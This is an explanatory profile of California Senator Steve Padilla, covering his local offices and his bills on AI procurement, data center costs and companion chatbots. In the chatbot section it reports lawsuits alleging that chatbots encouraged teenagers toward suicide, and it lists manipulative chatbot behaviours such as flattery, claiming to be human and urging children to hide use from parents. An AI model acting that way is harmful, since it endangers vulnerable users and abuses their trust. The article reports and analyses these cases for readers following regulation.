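# California State Senator Steve Padilla, from Chula Vista mayor to author of AI laws

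## Chula Vista, the port and the Coastal Commission, 1994–2022

Steve Padilla is a Democratic member of the California State Senate for District 18, which reaches from San Diego County into Imperial, Riverside and San Bernardino counties. Since January 2024 he has written a run of bills on artificial intelligence, on subjects from state purchasing to companion chatbots and data centers. Nearly all of his public life before that was local. He was a police detective in Chula Vista, a city between San Diego and the Mexican border, then a council member there and its mayor, and he sat on the boards of the regional port and the state's Coastal Commission. His offices, in order:

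- 1994–2002: Chula Vista City Council, two terms
- 2002–December 2006: mayor of Chula Vista
- 2005–2007: California Coastal Commission, first period
- 2009–2011: Board of Port Commissioners, Unified Port of San Diego
- 2016–December 2022: Chula Vista City Council, District 3 seat
- 2017–2022: California Coastal Commission, second period (vice-chair from December 2018, chair from December 2019)
- Since December 2022: California State Senate, District 18

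The early dates come from Padilla's official biography, published by the California Senate Democrats, and most of the later ones from the *Steve Padilla* entry in JoinCalifornia, an online register of the state's candidates. Some summaries give other dates for his time as mayor, which ended after he lost his bid for a second term in 2006. According to Ballotpedia's *Cheryl Cox*, his successor took office on December 5 of that year.

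Records like these can establish Padilla's offices, election margins and votes, but not why he ran or voted as he did. The surviving accounts of his motives come mostly from Padilla himself and from people who were running against him.

### How a California bill becomes law

The California legislature has two chambers, a 40-seat Senate and an 80-seat Assembly, and works in two-year sessions. A bill's number starts with SB (Senate Bill) or AB (Assembly Bill), depending on which chamber it began in, and numbering restarts each session.

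A senator's bill goes first to one or more policy committees on its subject, which hear witnesses and can amend the bill or vote it down. If the bill would cost the state money, it then goes to the appropriations committee, which puts costly bills on a list called the suspense file. In a single hearing, the committee releases some of the bills on the list and holds the rest, and it doesn't have to explain its decisions. A held bill normally goes no further. A released bill goes to the whole Senate, where most bills need 21 votes to pass. The bill then goes through the same stages in the Assembly, where the threshold is 41 votes on the floor. If the Assembly changes the text, the Senate must vote again to accept the changes. The governor can then sign the bill into law or veto it. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but almost never does.

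A bill can fail on the suspense file even with considerable public support. In October 2021 an undersea pipeline off the California coast ruptured and spilled nearly 25,000 gallons of oil. Four months later Senator Min introduced SB 953, which would have ended the remaining offshore oil and gas leases under the California State Lands Commission's control by the end of 2023. The commission (2022) reported that the bill was held on the Senate Appropriations suspense file. The governor signed AB 1832, another bill covered in the same report.

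### What the Coastal Commission decides

California voters created the Coastal Commission by initiative in 1972, and the legislature made it permanent with the Coastal Act of 1976. It oversees land use and development along the state's 1,100 miles of coastline, according to *Santa Cruz Supervisor Justin Cummings Selected to Chair California Coastal Commission* (2024), a notice from the California State Association of Counties. The commission judges large projects against the Coastal Act and the local coastal plan, and it can refuse a permit even when the governor wants the project.

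The commission has 12 voting members. The governor, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly each appoint two members of the public and two local elected officials from particular stretches of coast, according to the California Coastal Commission. Padilla was the Speaker's appointee both times. The post is not a full-time job. The Office of Speaker Anthony Rendon (2023) gave the pay as $100 a day when it announced Padilla's successor.

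### Police officer, council member, mayor

According to his official biography, Padilla was a police officer and detective. His campaign says he joined the Chula Vista Police Explorer Scouts at 18, entered the Southwestern College Police Academy in 1985 as its youngest cadet, and later specialized as a detective in protecting older people and children from domestic violence and abuse.

Padilla served on the city's Board of Ethics and its Safety Commission before he won a council seat in 1994, by about two to one in the runoff. He was the first person of color to win city office in Chula Vista. The city allowed only two council terms in a row, so in 2002 he ran for mayor instead, against Mary Salas, a fellow council member and ally. Salas led narrowly in the first round, but Padilla won the November runoff by 18,978 votes to 16,286 and became the city's first Latino mayor.

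Growth was the main issue in that campaign. Padilla proposed making developers pay for roads and public services before the city approved their projects, and he and Salas attacked each other for taking money from developers.

A mayor of Chula Vista has limited power. Voice of San Diego (2006), a local news site, wrote just before the June 2006 primary that a city manager ran the administration and answered to the mayor and a part-time council. Several people were therefore responsible for what the city did in those four years, and Padilla deserves somewhat less of both the credit and the blame than later campaigns gave him.

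By 2006 the city had about 225,000 people, 50,000 more than in 2000, and officials expected at least 75,000 more within two decades. Tract housing had spread across the east and increased property tax revenue, and the discretionary budget was growing by about 10 percent a year. People in the older western neighborhoods complained of potholes and crumbling or missing sidewalks. Padilla listed a new City Hall, a new police headquarters and a series of public workshops on city decisions among his achievements. His opponents accused him of trying to keep major development decisions behind closed doors.

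The bayfront was the biggest of the city's plans. In *Chula Vista Mayor’s Race Heats Up*, a report for the public broadcaster KPBS, Sharma (2006) called it the largest master-planned waterfront project on the West Coast, with a convention center, hotels and restaurants. Padilla counted getting the plan moving again as one of his main accomplishments, and his opponent supported it too. It was far from done when he left office. Voice of San Diego later described the waterfront deal as entering its last and hardest phase when Cox inherited it. Padilla's later campaign material credits him with "jump-starting" a development that the campaign says is worth 7,000 jobs.

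Redevelopment in the west of the city caused him more trouble. A developer proposed Espanada, a pair of 14-story condominium towers downtown, and neighborhood groups feared the city would use eminent domain to seize and clear a nearby apartment complex. The developer withdrew after Padilla told him he could no longer support the project. Padilla said he had never supported it, but some residents still saw him as its promoter. The dispute led to Proposition C, a June 2006 ballot measure to bar the city from taking private property for anything but parks and roads. Nearly all the candidates Voice of San Diego interviewed backed it, including some who wanted redevelopment.

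### The 2006 defeat

Observers told Voice of San Diego that Padilla had been quite popular a year before the primary. In the summer of 2005 he came out publicly as gay while in office. Over the following months the local press reported that the city was paying for his bodyguard, that he had repeatedly taken advances on his salary, and that he and the council members were drawing pay for serving on a redevelopment agency that had not yet met.

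The bodyguard became the best-known of these stories. The city had hired him after anonymous threats against the mayor, and Padilla, under political criticism, dismissed him before the contract ran out. Cheryl Cox, a school board member and former principal who was running against Padilla, told Sharma that the city had spent $40,000 on a guard who stayed at home from March to June, more than some full-time city employees earned in a year. Padilla replied that the mayor of San Diego had five police detectives around the clock at nearly half a million dollars a year, while he had hired one private guard for weekday office hours. His reply defended a mayor's need for protection but did not address Cox's complaint that the city had paid for months of protection nobody used.

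Cox objected that the salary advance program was meant for employees in dire circumstances and that Padilla had used it ten times to settle his own accounts. Padilla replied that the money was his own salary and that he had taken it while refinancing his house to repay his father. He countered with a $2 million bank loan that Cox and her husband had taken 21 years earlier, when her husband was mayor.

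The dispute over the city's reserves was more about policy. Cox's campaign held that reserves had fallen from $40 million to $10 million during Padilla's term. Padilla told Sharma in October 2006, "Our budgets are balanced with a strong reserve." Years later, when Chula Vista was in serious financial difficulty under Cox, Voice of San Diego reported that previous administrations had steadily eaten into the reserves and left the city almost completely exposed. That supports Cox's claim that reserves were falling and makes "strong" hard to defend. But it also spreads the responsibility over more than one administration, and Cox herself maintained that nobody could have foreseen the scale of the later financial trouble.

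In the June primary, Cox took about 41 percent of the vote, the incumbent Padilla 31 percent and Steve Castaneda 25 percent. Castaneda, a council member, had supported Padilla only months earlier. Padilla said before the runoff that his own polling showed him ahead by as much as eight points, but he lost by about eight and a half. The County of San Diego's *General Election* (2006) lists the official returns as 23,124 votes (54.07 percent) for Cox and 19,509 (45.61 percent) for Padilla.

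That December, Voice of San Diego (2006) attributed the result to Cox's name and money, as well as Padilla's "political miscues" and the accusations of ethical lapses. Cox had taught and run schools in the city for years, and her husband, Greg Cox, was the area's county supervisor and a former mayor. She had more financial support than Padilla, with money from individuals, business groups and the Republican Party. Democrats led by about five points in registration, but the mayoral ballot carried no party labels, which helped Cox as a Republican. How much the scandals contributed is uncertain. Most of the voters the same outlet had interviewed at a farmers' market before the primary saw the stories as ordinary electioneering, though a few wondered whether the mismanagement went further. One resident told Sharma she regretted voting for Padilla four years earlier.

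### The port and the two-vote loss

Padilla's first period on the Coastal Commission ended in 2007, soon after he lost the mayor's office. He returned to public office in 2009 as a commissioner of the Unified Port of San Diego, the public district that had worked with Chula Vista on the bayfront plan. In January 2011 the Chula Vista council, which controlled the appointment, voted three to two against giving him a full four-year term, a few hours after he had been sworn in as the port board's vice-chairman.

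He ran for the council again in 2014, for a citywide seat, against John McCann, a Republican and former council member. The County of San Diego's *Gubernatorial General Election* (2014) records 18,448 votes for McCann and 18,446 for Padilla. The county Democratic Party paid for a recount, but Padilla called it off after a week. He thought it was unlikely to change the result, and Times of San Diego (2014) printed his statement that "many valid ballots are not being counted." A court case followed over 12 ballots with addresses that did not match the voters' registrations. The lawyer John Moot argued that officials should have counted them. Times of San Diego later reported that a panel of judges had upheld an earlier ruling for McCann.

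Chula Vista adopted council districts in 2015, so Padilla faced only the voters of District 3 when he ran again in 2016. According to Ballot Book's *City of Chula Vista*, he beat Jason Paguio by 12,720 votes to 10,016 and held the seat in 2020 by 19,359 votes to 15,016. Some online tables list the 2016 figures under his 1998 race, which cannot be right because the figures are from a district contest and the city had no districts in 1998.

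### Chair of the Coastal Commission

Speaker Anthony Rendon returned Padilla to the Coastal Commission in May 2017 as the representative for the San Diego coast. His colleagues made him vice-chair on December 12, 2018 (The Log, *Dayna Bochco remains as chair of California Coastal Commission*), and elected him chair without opposition on December 13, 2019. Times of San Diego (2019) reported that he was the first openly LGBT chair and the first from San Diego County in several decades. He named climate change, public access to the coast, opposition to offshore drilling and environmental justice as his priorities. In March 2020 he became the first elected official in California to test positive for COVID-19, and he spent three weeks in intensive care, including 11 days on a ventilator.

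The best-documented decision of this period came after Donne Brownsey had succeeded him as chair. Poseidon Water wanted to build a $1.4 billion plant in Huntington Beach to turn seawater into drinking water. Governor Gavin Newsom, who would later sign some of Padilla's bills and veto others, had repeatedly called for the state to draw water from the ocean during the drought. On May 12, 2022, the commissioners rejected the plant 11 to 0 after a ten-hour hearing, according to the law firm Nossaman. *California Coastal Commission rejects plan for Poseidon desalination plant* (2022), in the Los Angeles Times, described the vote as a show of independence from the governor. The commission's staff had recommended denial because the plan conflicted with coastal policies on hazards, marine life and wetlands, and because it would probably burden poorer communities in ways that were still unclear.

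Padilla himself voted for denial, according to the roll call published by Orange County Coastkeeper, although commissioners may send an alternate in their place. Coastkeeper had campaigned against the plant, but its list of eleven names matches Nossaman's count, and because the vote was unanimous, the group had nothing to gain from changing a name. Every commissioner present followed the staff's advice, so it is hard to tell from the vote what Padilla's own reasons were.

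Padilla won election to the State Senate in November 2022 and gave up his city council seat effective December 6. The new mayor, John McCann, signed the Chula Vista City Council's *Resolution No. 2022-285* (2022), which declared the seat vacant.

Padilla probably left the Coastal Commission in December 2022, when he left the council, because he held one of the seats for local elected officials. Sources disagree about the date. JoinCalifornia gives 2022, while some profiles still list him as a sitting member. His term was due to end on May 20, 2025, but on February 22, 2023, the Speaker appointed Paloma Aguirre, the mayor of Imperial Beach, to serve the remainder. The City of Imperial Beach's *Imperial Beach Mayor Paloma Aguirre Appointed to the California Coastal Commission* (2023) announced her appointment and called Padilla a former commissioner.

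## The State Senate seat, committee posts, and bills on AI purchasing and data centers

Padilla won the District 18 Senate seat on November 8, 2022, with 115,103 votes (59.8 percent) to 77,223 for the Republican Alejandro Galicia, according to Ballotpedia. He had also entered the race in District 40 but did not stay in it. District 18 follows the Mexican border from Imperial Beach, Chula Vista and National City to the Imperial Valley, and reaches north to the Coachella Valley and the towns along the Colorado River. Most of its people live in southern San Diego County, where Padilla had already held office.

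His first term ends on December 7, 2026. He ran again that year, and in March Ballotpedia listed no other candidate for the June primary. The Secretary of State normally certifies November results in mid-December.

### Committee posts

Ballotpedia lists these assignments:

- 2023–24: Agriculture; Budget and Fiscal Review; Governmental Organization; Housing; Natural Resources and Water; Legislative Budget; Climate Change Policies
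- 2025–26: Governmental Organization (chair); Agriculture; Environmental Quality; Health; Housing; Insurance; Fairs, Allocation and Classification

Governmental Organization is the closest of these to a technology committee. In April 2024, when Padilla was an ordinary member, it passed one of his AI bills, SB 893, by 14 to 0. It also receives a yearly inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 893 (Padilla)* (2024) explains. An automated decision system is software that makes or materially assists decisions about people, for instance by screening benefit claims.

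Padilla did not sit on the Energy, Utilities and Communications Committee, which heard his main data center bill in 2026, so his committee posts gave him little direct control over the bill.

### The 2024 package

Padilla introduced his first two AI bills in January 2024. SB 892 dealt with software the state buys, and SB 893 would have created a public center for AI research.

SB 892 would have required the California Department of Technology to write a standard for buying automated decision systems. Under the version described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 892 (Padilla)* (2024), the standard had to include a risk assessment, an equity assessment, an assessment of how closely people oversee the system, and a list of uses for which the state could not buy such software. Every later contract would have needed a completed risk assessment and a right for the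 state to end the contract after a serious breach. Each contract would also have had to provide for notifying people affected by the system and telling them how to appeal or opt out.

One example the committee's staff gave of what could go wrong without such checks was a 2007 tool that estimated whether a woman could safely give birth vaginally after a cesarean. A study ten years later found that the tool rated Black and Latino women as less likely to succeed than white women, and the staff wrote that doctors performed more cesareans on them as a result.

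In his statement to the committee, Padilla called California one of the world's largest buyers of technology and said it could use its spending to influence the standards companies build to. He also argued that Congress had failed to act and that the state could not wait for it.

The bill passed the Senate 37 to 0, and in early July the committee's staff recorded no opposition. The committee then added a moratorium that barred state agencies from buying new automated decision systems until the department had adopted its standard. By September the bill had a start date of January 1, 2027, and an exemption for projects approved earlier through the state budget.

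On September 11, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and four other business groups asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 892 (CCIA, 2024). They argued that the department had little experience writing regulations and that, under the moratorium, purchases would stop for an unknown time if it missed the deadline. They also thought the bill's definition was too broad. An earlier law, AB 302, had used the same definition only to list high-risk systems, but SB 892 would have applied its contract rules to low-risk data analysis as well. Finally, they doubted that the exemption would work, because the budget process does not approve every project individually.

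Newsom vetoed the bill on September 20. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that he shared Padilla's aim, but that parts of the bill would disrupt work already under way, delay technology projects and raise their cost. He pointed to the AB 302 inventory and to his own 2023 executive order on AI in state government. He also objected to new costs that the 2024 budget did not cover.

Newsom's complaint about disruption overlaps with the industry's, but that is weak evidence that the letter persuaded him. The bill would have changed how his administration bought software, so his departments had reason to raise the same problem. He did not repeat the industry's complaint about the definition. The Assembly committee's amendments added the moratorium, which the business groups attacked first, so the bill Newsom rejected was not entirely Padilla's design.

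SB 893 would have created a research hub, bringing several state agencies together to give researchers access to government data and computing power. Padilla said this would keep AI from belonging only to large companies. The Assembly committee's staff warned that the original text amounted to a blanket exemption from the state's main law on personal data held by agencies. The committee limited access to researchers at academic institutions, excluded personal information and required the state's privacy agency to review data before release.

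Stanford and the University of California supported SB 893. So did all five of the business groups that later asked for a veto of SB 892, which suggests that they objected to its purchasing rules and not to Padilla's interest in AI generally. The Senate passed SB 893 by a vote of 37 to 0 on May 23, on a calendar for uncontroversial bills. The Assembly Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file on August 7 and held it there on August 15, according to *SB 893*, a record of the bill kept by the nonprofit news organization CalMatters.

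Cost is the most likely reason. The Department of Technology alone expected to spend about $2.9 million in the first year and $4.2 million each year after that, and it warned that private employers often paid AI specialists two or three times a state salary.

Both bills passed the Senate unanimously but later failed. SB 892 received 37 votes there, ten more than the 27 needed to override a veto, but the veto stood.

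### How data center costs reach a household bill

In 2025 Padilla turned to data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI services. He was concerned about who pays for the power lines, substations and generating capacity they need. CalMatters, citing the California Energy Commission, reported that by the end of that year developers had asked for 18.7 gigawatts of capacity in California, more than enough for every household in the state. Many of those requests were speculative.

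In an invented example, a utility's only customers are 100,000 identical households. Each pays $150 a month, $100 for electricity and $50 for the grid, so the utility collects $60 million a year for the grid. Then a data center connects. It needs upgrades that cost $12 million a year, and it uses a tenth of all the electricity sold.

| Situation | Grid costs per year | Grid charge per household per month | Household's monthly bill |
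|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $60 million | $50 | $150 |
| Data center connects, costs shared by use | $72 million | $54 | $154 |
| Data center closes early, costs shared by use | $72 million | $60 | $160 |
| Data center pays for its own upgrades | $72 million | $50 | $150 |

When everyone shares the costs by use, the data center pays a tenth of $72 million, or $7.2 million. That is $4.8 million less than the upgrades cost, and the households pay the difference. If the data center closes after a few years, the utility still has to pay for the equipment, and the households cover that entire expense, which regulators call a stranded cost.

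A special tariff is a separate electricity rate for one class of customer, in this case large data centers. It can charge them for upgrades made to serve them and require minimum payments or an exit fee in case they leave.

A new data center doesn't always raise other people's bills. If the upgrades in the example cost only $3 million a year, each household's grid charge would fall to $47.25, because the data center would also help pay for the old grid. When the Senate passed his 2026 bills, Padilla said such projects could support the grid and the local economy if "done correctly," according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *Bills Protecting Ratepayers from Data Center Costs and Incentivizing Sustainable Tech Infrastructure*.

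### SB 57, from a tariff to a study

SB 57 began as a plan for a special tariff. Earlier drafts also required data centers to install large batteries to help the grid during peak demand, and pushed utilities to supply the centers with fully carbon-free electricity by 2030, years ahead of the state's general target. Lawmakers removed these provisions in a year when, CalMatters reported, technology companies, business groups and the governor resisted the wider effort to regulate data centers.

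The remaining bill, the California Legislature's *SB 57* (2025), authorized the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which sets the rates of investor-owned utilities, to assess how data centers affect other customers' costs, with a report due by 2027. Newsom approved it on October 11, 2025, the same month he signed Padilla's SB 243 on companion chatbots.

Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for The Utility Reform Network, which represents utility customers, called the measure "toothless" because the CPUC could already study the question. Padilla largely agreed. He told CalMatters that he would have preferred a different version, but that this one at least settled the commission's authority and could frame later debates. His office titled its announcement *Legislation to Protect California Ratepayers from Paying for Data Centers' Energy Costs*, but the law would not protect ratepayers from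 any costs until someone acted on the study.

SB 57 was the only one of that year's data center bills to become law. Newsom vetoed a requirement that data centers report their water use, saying he did not want to impose it "without understanding the full impact on businesses." An Assembly bill on reporting electricity use stalled on the Senate's suspense file, and Padilla postponed a separate bill on clean-power incentives until 2026.

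### The tariff returns in SB 886

In January 2026, without waiting for the CPUC's study, Padilla introduced SB 886 with Senator Jerry McNerney to create the tariff that had been removed from SB 57.

In March, the bill covered any new customer that connected directly to the high-voltage transmission network and needed at least 75 megawatts at its peak, according to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 886* (2026). A later version applied only to data centers but lowered the threshold to 25 megawatts, according to the California Legislature's *SB 886*. It also required the CPUC to prevent stranded costs and keep costs from being shifted to other customers.

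On August 28, lawmakers announced a compromise that joined SB 886 to AB 2383, a bill by Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm that advises energy and property companies, described the package as a set of special rates with financial penalties for data centers that grow more slowly than planned or leave early. Developers must also disclose when they have applied to several utilities for the same project, a practice that inflates forecasts of demand. Padilla's office said in *Nation-Leading Data Center Regulations Head to Governor's Desk* that data centers would pay for all the transmission upgrades needed to connect them and all the generation needed to serve them, and would cover more of the costs of wildfires and wildfire prevention than they do now.

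### SB 887 and the Imperial County project

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires environmental review of many projects before approval, but exempts some categories of project. SB 887 barred data centers from those categorical exemptions, as the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *SB 887 (Padilla)* (2026) explains. In return, projects that met certain criteria could qualify for a faster process. According to the governor's office, developers must show that such a project will not shift costs to other electricity customers, and the project must meet state standards for energy, water and fuel use.

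The bill grew out of a dispute in Padilla's district. A developer had proposed a 330-megawatt data center in Imperial County, and the county treated it as exempt from CEQA. Padilla's office called it the largest data center project in California and accused the developer of making a "backroom deal" to avoid review without giving the community a say. This is one side's account, and a press release is not enough to establish that there was a secret deal. The exemption alone was enough to explain Padilla's interest, since he had spent years as a coastal commissioner judging whether large projects met environmental rules.

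Imperial County gets its electricity from the Imperial Irrigation District, a public agency whose rates the CPUC does not set. The tariff in SB 886 applies to investor-owned utilities, so it would not protect the district's customers from that project's costs. This made SB 887 the more important bill for Padilla's constituents in the Imperial Valley.

The Assembly committee and the governor's office described the bill as a ban on blanket CEQA exemptions for data centers. CEQA has other kinds of exemptions, so it is unclear whether all data center projects would have to undergo environmental review, as Padilla's office announced in a press release.

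### Objections and replies

The industry's main complaint was that the bills singled it out. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, told CalMatters that any new requirement should apply to all large electricity users. The March version of SB 886 came close to this, but later changes moved the bill away from the industry's position. Diorio's principle has a reasonable basis, since a factory that closes early can also leave grid costs unrecovered. The argument for treating data centers separately is that their demand is large and uncertain.

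Opponents also warned that developers would build elsewhere. Ahmad Thomas, head of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, pointed to a $40 billion Google project in Texas. A Stanford report from September 2025 listed what California could lose if construction moved out of state, including property tax revenue and, most important to labor, union construction jobs.

Shaolei Ren, an AI researcher at UC Riverside, answered that companies build data centers where energy, land and local rules are favorable, which has little to do with where AI researchers live. Freedman argued that companies worried about the price of power would not be applying to build in California, because its rates are already high. He thought they probably care more about speed, so the state could offer them faster approvals in exchange for paying grid costs. SB 887's faster process for qualifying projects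 resembles that bargain.

Padilla replied that the companies had already promised to be good neighbors and that his bills would make those promises "legally enforceable." This answers the complaint about fairness better than the one about jobs, because a company can sincerely intend to pay its share and still choose a state that requires less.

### Passage, signature and the governor's change of course

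Both bills passed on August 31, 2026, the last day of the session. The Senate approved SB 886 by 28 to 10 and SB 887 by 29 to 8. The Assembly approved SB 886 by 49 to 7 and SB 887 by 42 to 10, only one vote more than SB 887 needed. On SB 887, 28 of the Assembly's 80 seats had no vote recorded. California legislators often withhold a vote when they don't want to oppose a colleague openly, so more members probably had doubts about the bill than the ten who voted no.

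Newsom signed both on September 21 as part of a package of seven data center laws. His office said the laws would keep data centers from passing infrastructure costs to other electricity customers (Xinhua, *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules*, 2026). The governor said California did not have to "sell out Californians" to innovate (Maxwell, *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash*, 2026).

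Newsom signed water reporting rules similar to those in a bill he had vetoed a year earlier. He faced public pressure over data centers. In a July poll by the Public Policy Institute of California, nearly three-quarters of Californians opposed an AI data center in their community. St. John reported in *Major data center bills advance in California despite industry pushback* that 74 percent of respondents in a second poll, commissioned by a group that supported Padilla's bills, wanted data centers to cover their own costs and use clean energy. Newsom also had reasons to hesitate. In May he had called the effect on electricity costs a "legit issue" but not the main one, and an analyst told Government Technology that technology donors were a critical part of his fundraising base.

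Vote totals were a poor predictor of what happened to the four Padilla bills that the governor acted on. SB 892 had no votes against it in the Senate, but the governor vetoed it. SB 886 and SB 887 became law despite steady opposition, largely from Republicans. SB 57 also became law, but only after it lost the tariff that was its purpose.

Negotiation explains more of the difference. Newsom helped settle the terms of SB 886 in the August 28 compromise, before either chamber took its final vote. The roll calls don't record what the governor asked for, what Padilla gave up, or how much of the final text came from Zbur, whose bill carried the other half of the agreement. Padilla kept the tariff on the agenda for two years and has a good claim to credit for its return, but the people who made it acceptable to Newsom also deserve some.

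To set rates under the laws, the CPUC must now decide which data centers the tariff covers and how to calculate their share of each cost. Utilities may sign interim agreements with developers before it finishes.

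## The chatbot bills of 2025 and 2026 and what became of them

Padilla introduced SB 243, on companion chatbots, on January 30, 2025, and Newsom signed it on October 13. By the end of summer 2026, the Senate had passed four more of Padilla's chatbot bills, on sexual content, toys, therapy and child safety.

### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes customer service and workplace bots, game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots too, because it depends on what a system can do rather than how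 it is marketed.

Since January 1, 2026, an operator, meaning whoever makes such a chatbot available to users in California, has had to:

1. tell users clearly that they are talking to AI, if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was a human;
2. maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line;
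3. warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors;
4. tell any user it knows to be a minor that the chatbot is AI, and repeat this at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break;
5. take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing known minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The law requires only the number of crisis referrals and a description of the operator's protocols, although Padilla's office said the reports would cover the connection between chatbot use and suicidal thoughts. A high number of referrals could mean that many users are in distress, or just that the service is popular or is sensitive in detecting distress.

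SB 243 gives anyone injured by a violation a private right of action, so they can sue without waiting for the government. They can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Someone who lost $300 through two violations could recover $2,000 plus those fees. The law doesn't assign enforcement to any agency, so it depends heavily on people being willing to sue.

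### Two deaths and the votes

Much of the case for SB 243 rested on the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who ended his life in 2024 after forming a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made it. She claimed the company had used addictive design features and the chatbot had urged her son to "come home" seconds before he died. Garcia held a press conference with Padilla and testified for the bill at several hearings, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*.

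After the signing, Garcia said that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a child about suicide. That overstates the law, which requires a protocol for preventing such content but can't guarantee that the protocol will always work.

In August 2025, while SB 243 was still in the Assembly, Padilla learned of the death of Adam Raine, a California teenager whom ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged to end his life. He wrote to every member of the legislature about the need for safeguards. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1 on September 10, with 20 members not voting, and the Senate approved the final text 33 to 3 the next day.

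In June the Senate had given the bill only 28 votes, according to *CA SB243* (2025), a record kept by the legislative tracking service LegiScan. Raine's death may have won over some of the five additional senators, but the Assembly's September 4 amendments could also have made the bill easier to support.

### Why child-safety groups turned against it

Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project withdrew their support for SB 243 just before its final passage because they thought negotiations had weakened it. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that one group objected to the new exemptions for video games and smart speakers and to later deadlines. Newsom's office had been consulted on the last amendments.

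Critics had two main complaints about the wording, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight*. The more serious problem was that the protections for minors applied only if the operator knew the user was a minor, which gave companies a reason not to ask users their age. The other was that the duty to disclose AI to other users depended on whether a "reasonable person" would be misled, which invited disputes.

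These groups preferred AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. Compliance with SB 243 depended on the precautions an operator took rather than on what its chatbot could do.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 hours after signing SB 243, Newsday reported. He supported AB 1064's aim but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. His concern about the wording was reasonable, because a general-purpose chatbot can produce almost any text, and a company that could not rule out a harmful answer might have had to exclude children altogether. Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill targeted the most harmful features, such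 as erotica and addictive engagement, and would still have allowed educational tools.

The technology industry was divided over SB 243. CCIA, which had asked Newsom to veto SB 892 a year earlier, came to accept SB 243 as the milder alternative to AB 1064, as did the Chamber of Progress. TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, continued to oppose both SB 243 and AB 1064.

SB 243's supporters mostly defended it as a beginning. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at UC Berkeley, and Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition both called it a first step, and Padilla said it would be "the bedrock for further regulation." Tom Pickett, whose company Headspace runs a mental health chatbot, told Axios it struck a "reasonable balance." None of these comments answered the complaint about the word "knows." Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had supported each other's bills and hoped Newsom would sign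 both.

### Adam's Law

In his veto message, Newsom promised to develop a bill the next year that built on SB 243. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Padilla's partners chaired two of the three Assembly committees that had to approve the bill. Bauer-Kahan led the privacy committee, and Wicks led the Appropriations Committee, where SB 893 had died in 2024.

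SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is far longer than that of SB 243 and deals with both of the previous year's disputes.

SB 1119 requires operators either to establish users' ages by some method beyond asking, known as age assurance, or to give every user the protections meant for children. This is meant to remove the incentive not to ask. For apps, operators can rely on AB 1043, a 2025 law by Wicks under which a phone's operating system collects the user's age at setup and passes an age bracket to the app. Web browsers may provide no such signal, and Eichen and Leong explain that operators must then meet the standard in the state's 2024 social media law. The Attorney General's proposed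 rules under that law allow face analysis, government identification and cryptographic checks, but not a user's own word, so some adults may have to prove their age to avoid the limits for children.

AB 1064's test of what a chatbot could do gave way to a duty to take "reasonable measures." The list of outputs that operators must try to prevent is long. With a child user, a chatbot may not:

- encourage self-harm, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
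- express romantic interest or engage in sexual material;
- claim to be conscious or human;
- use excessive flattery or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- discourage breaks, or tell the child to hide its use from parents.

This covers more kinds of manipulation than SB 243 did, but a company can defend itself by showing that its precautions were reasonable.

An operator that lets children use its chatbots must assess the risk of physical, financial, psychological, privacy and discrimination harms to them before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. It must record how it tested for those harms and what it did to reduce them. It may not sell children's personal information or use what it knows about them to target advertising in their chats.

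An operator must have its first independent audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot, whichever is later, and then another every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The operator sends a summary of each audit to the Attorney General and posts a shorter one online. The Attorney General can demand the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential.

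The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a bill on AI auditing. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists AB 1405 among the new laws. The version that applies should therefore omit SB 1119's own rules on auditors' independence and the requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury.

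Lawmakers weakened the bill in other ways. Earlier versions imposed a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk, allowed punitive damages and required the Attorney General to report publicly each year on the audits, according to successive CalMatters summaries (2026). The final law does none of these things. Wicks said the authors had negotiated for months and kept the essential safeguards.

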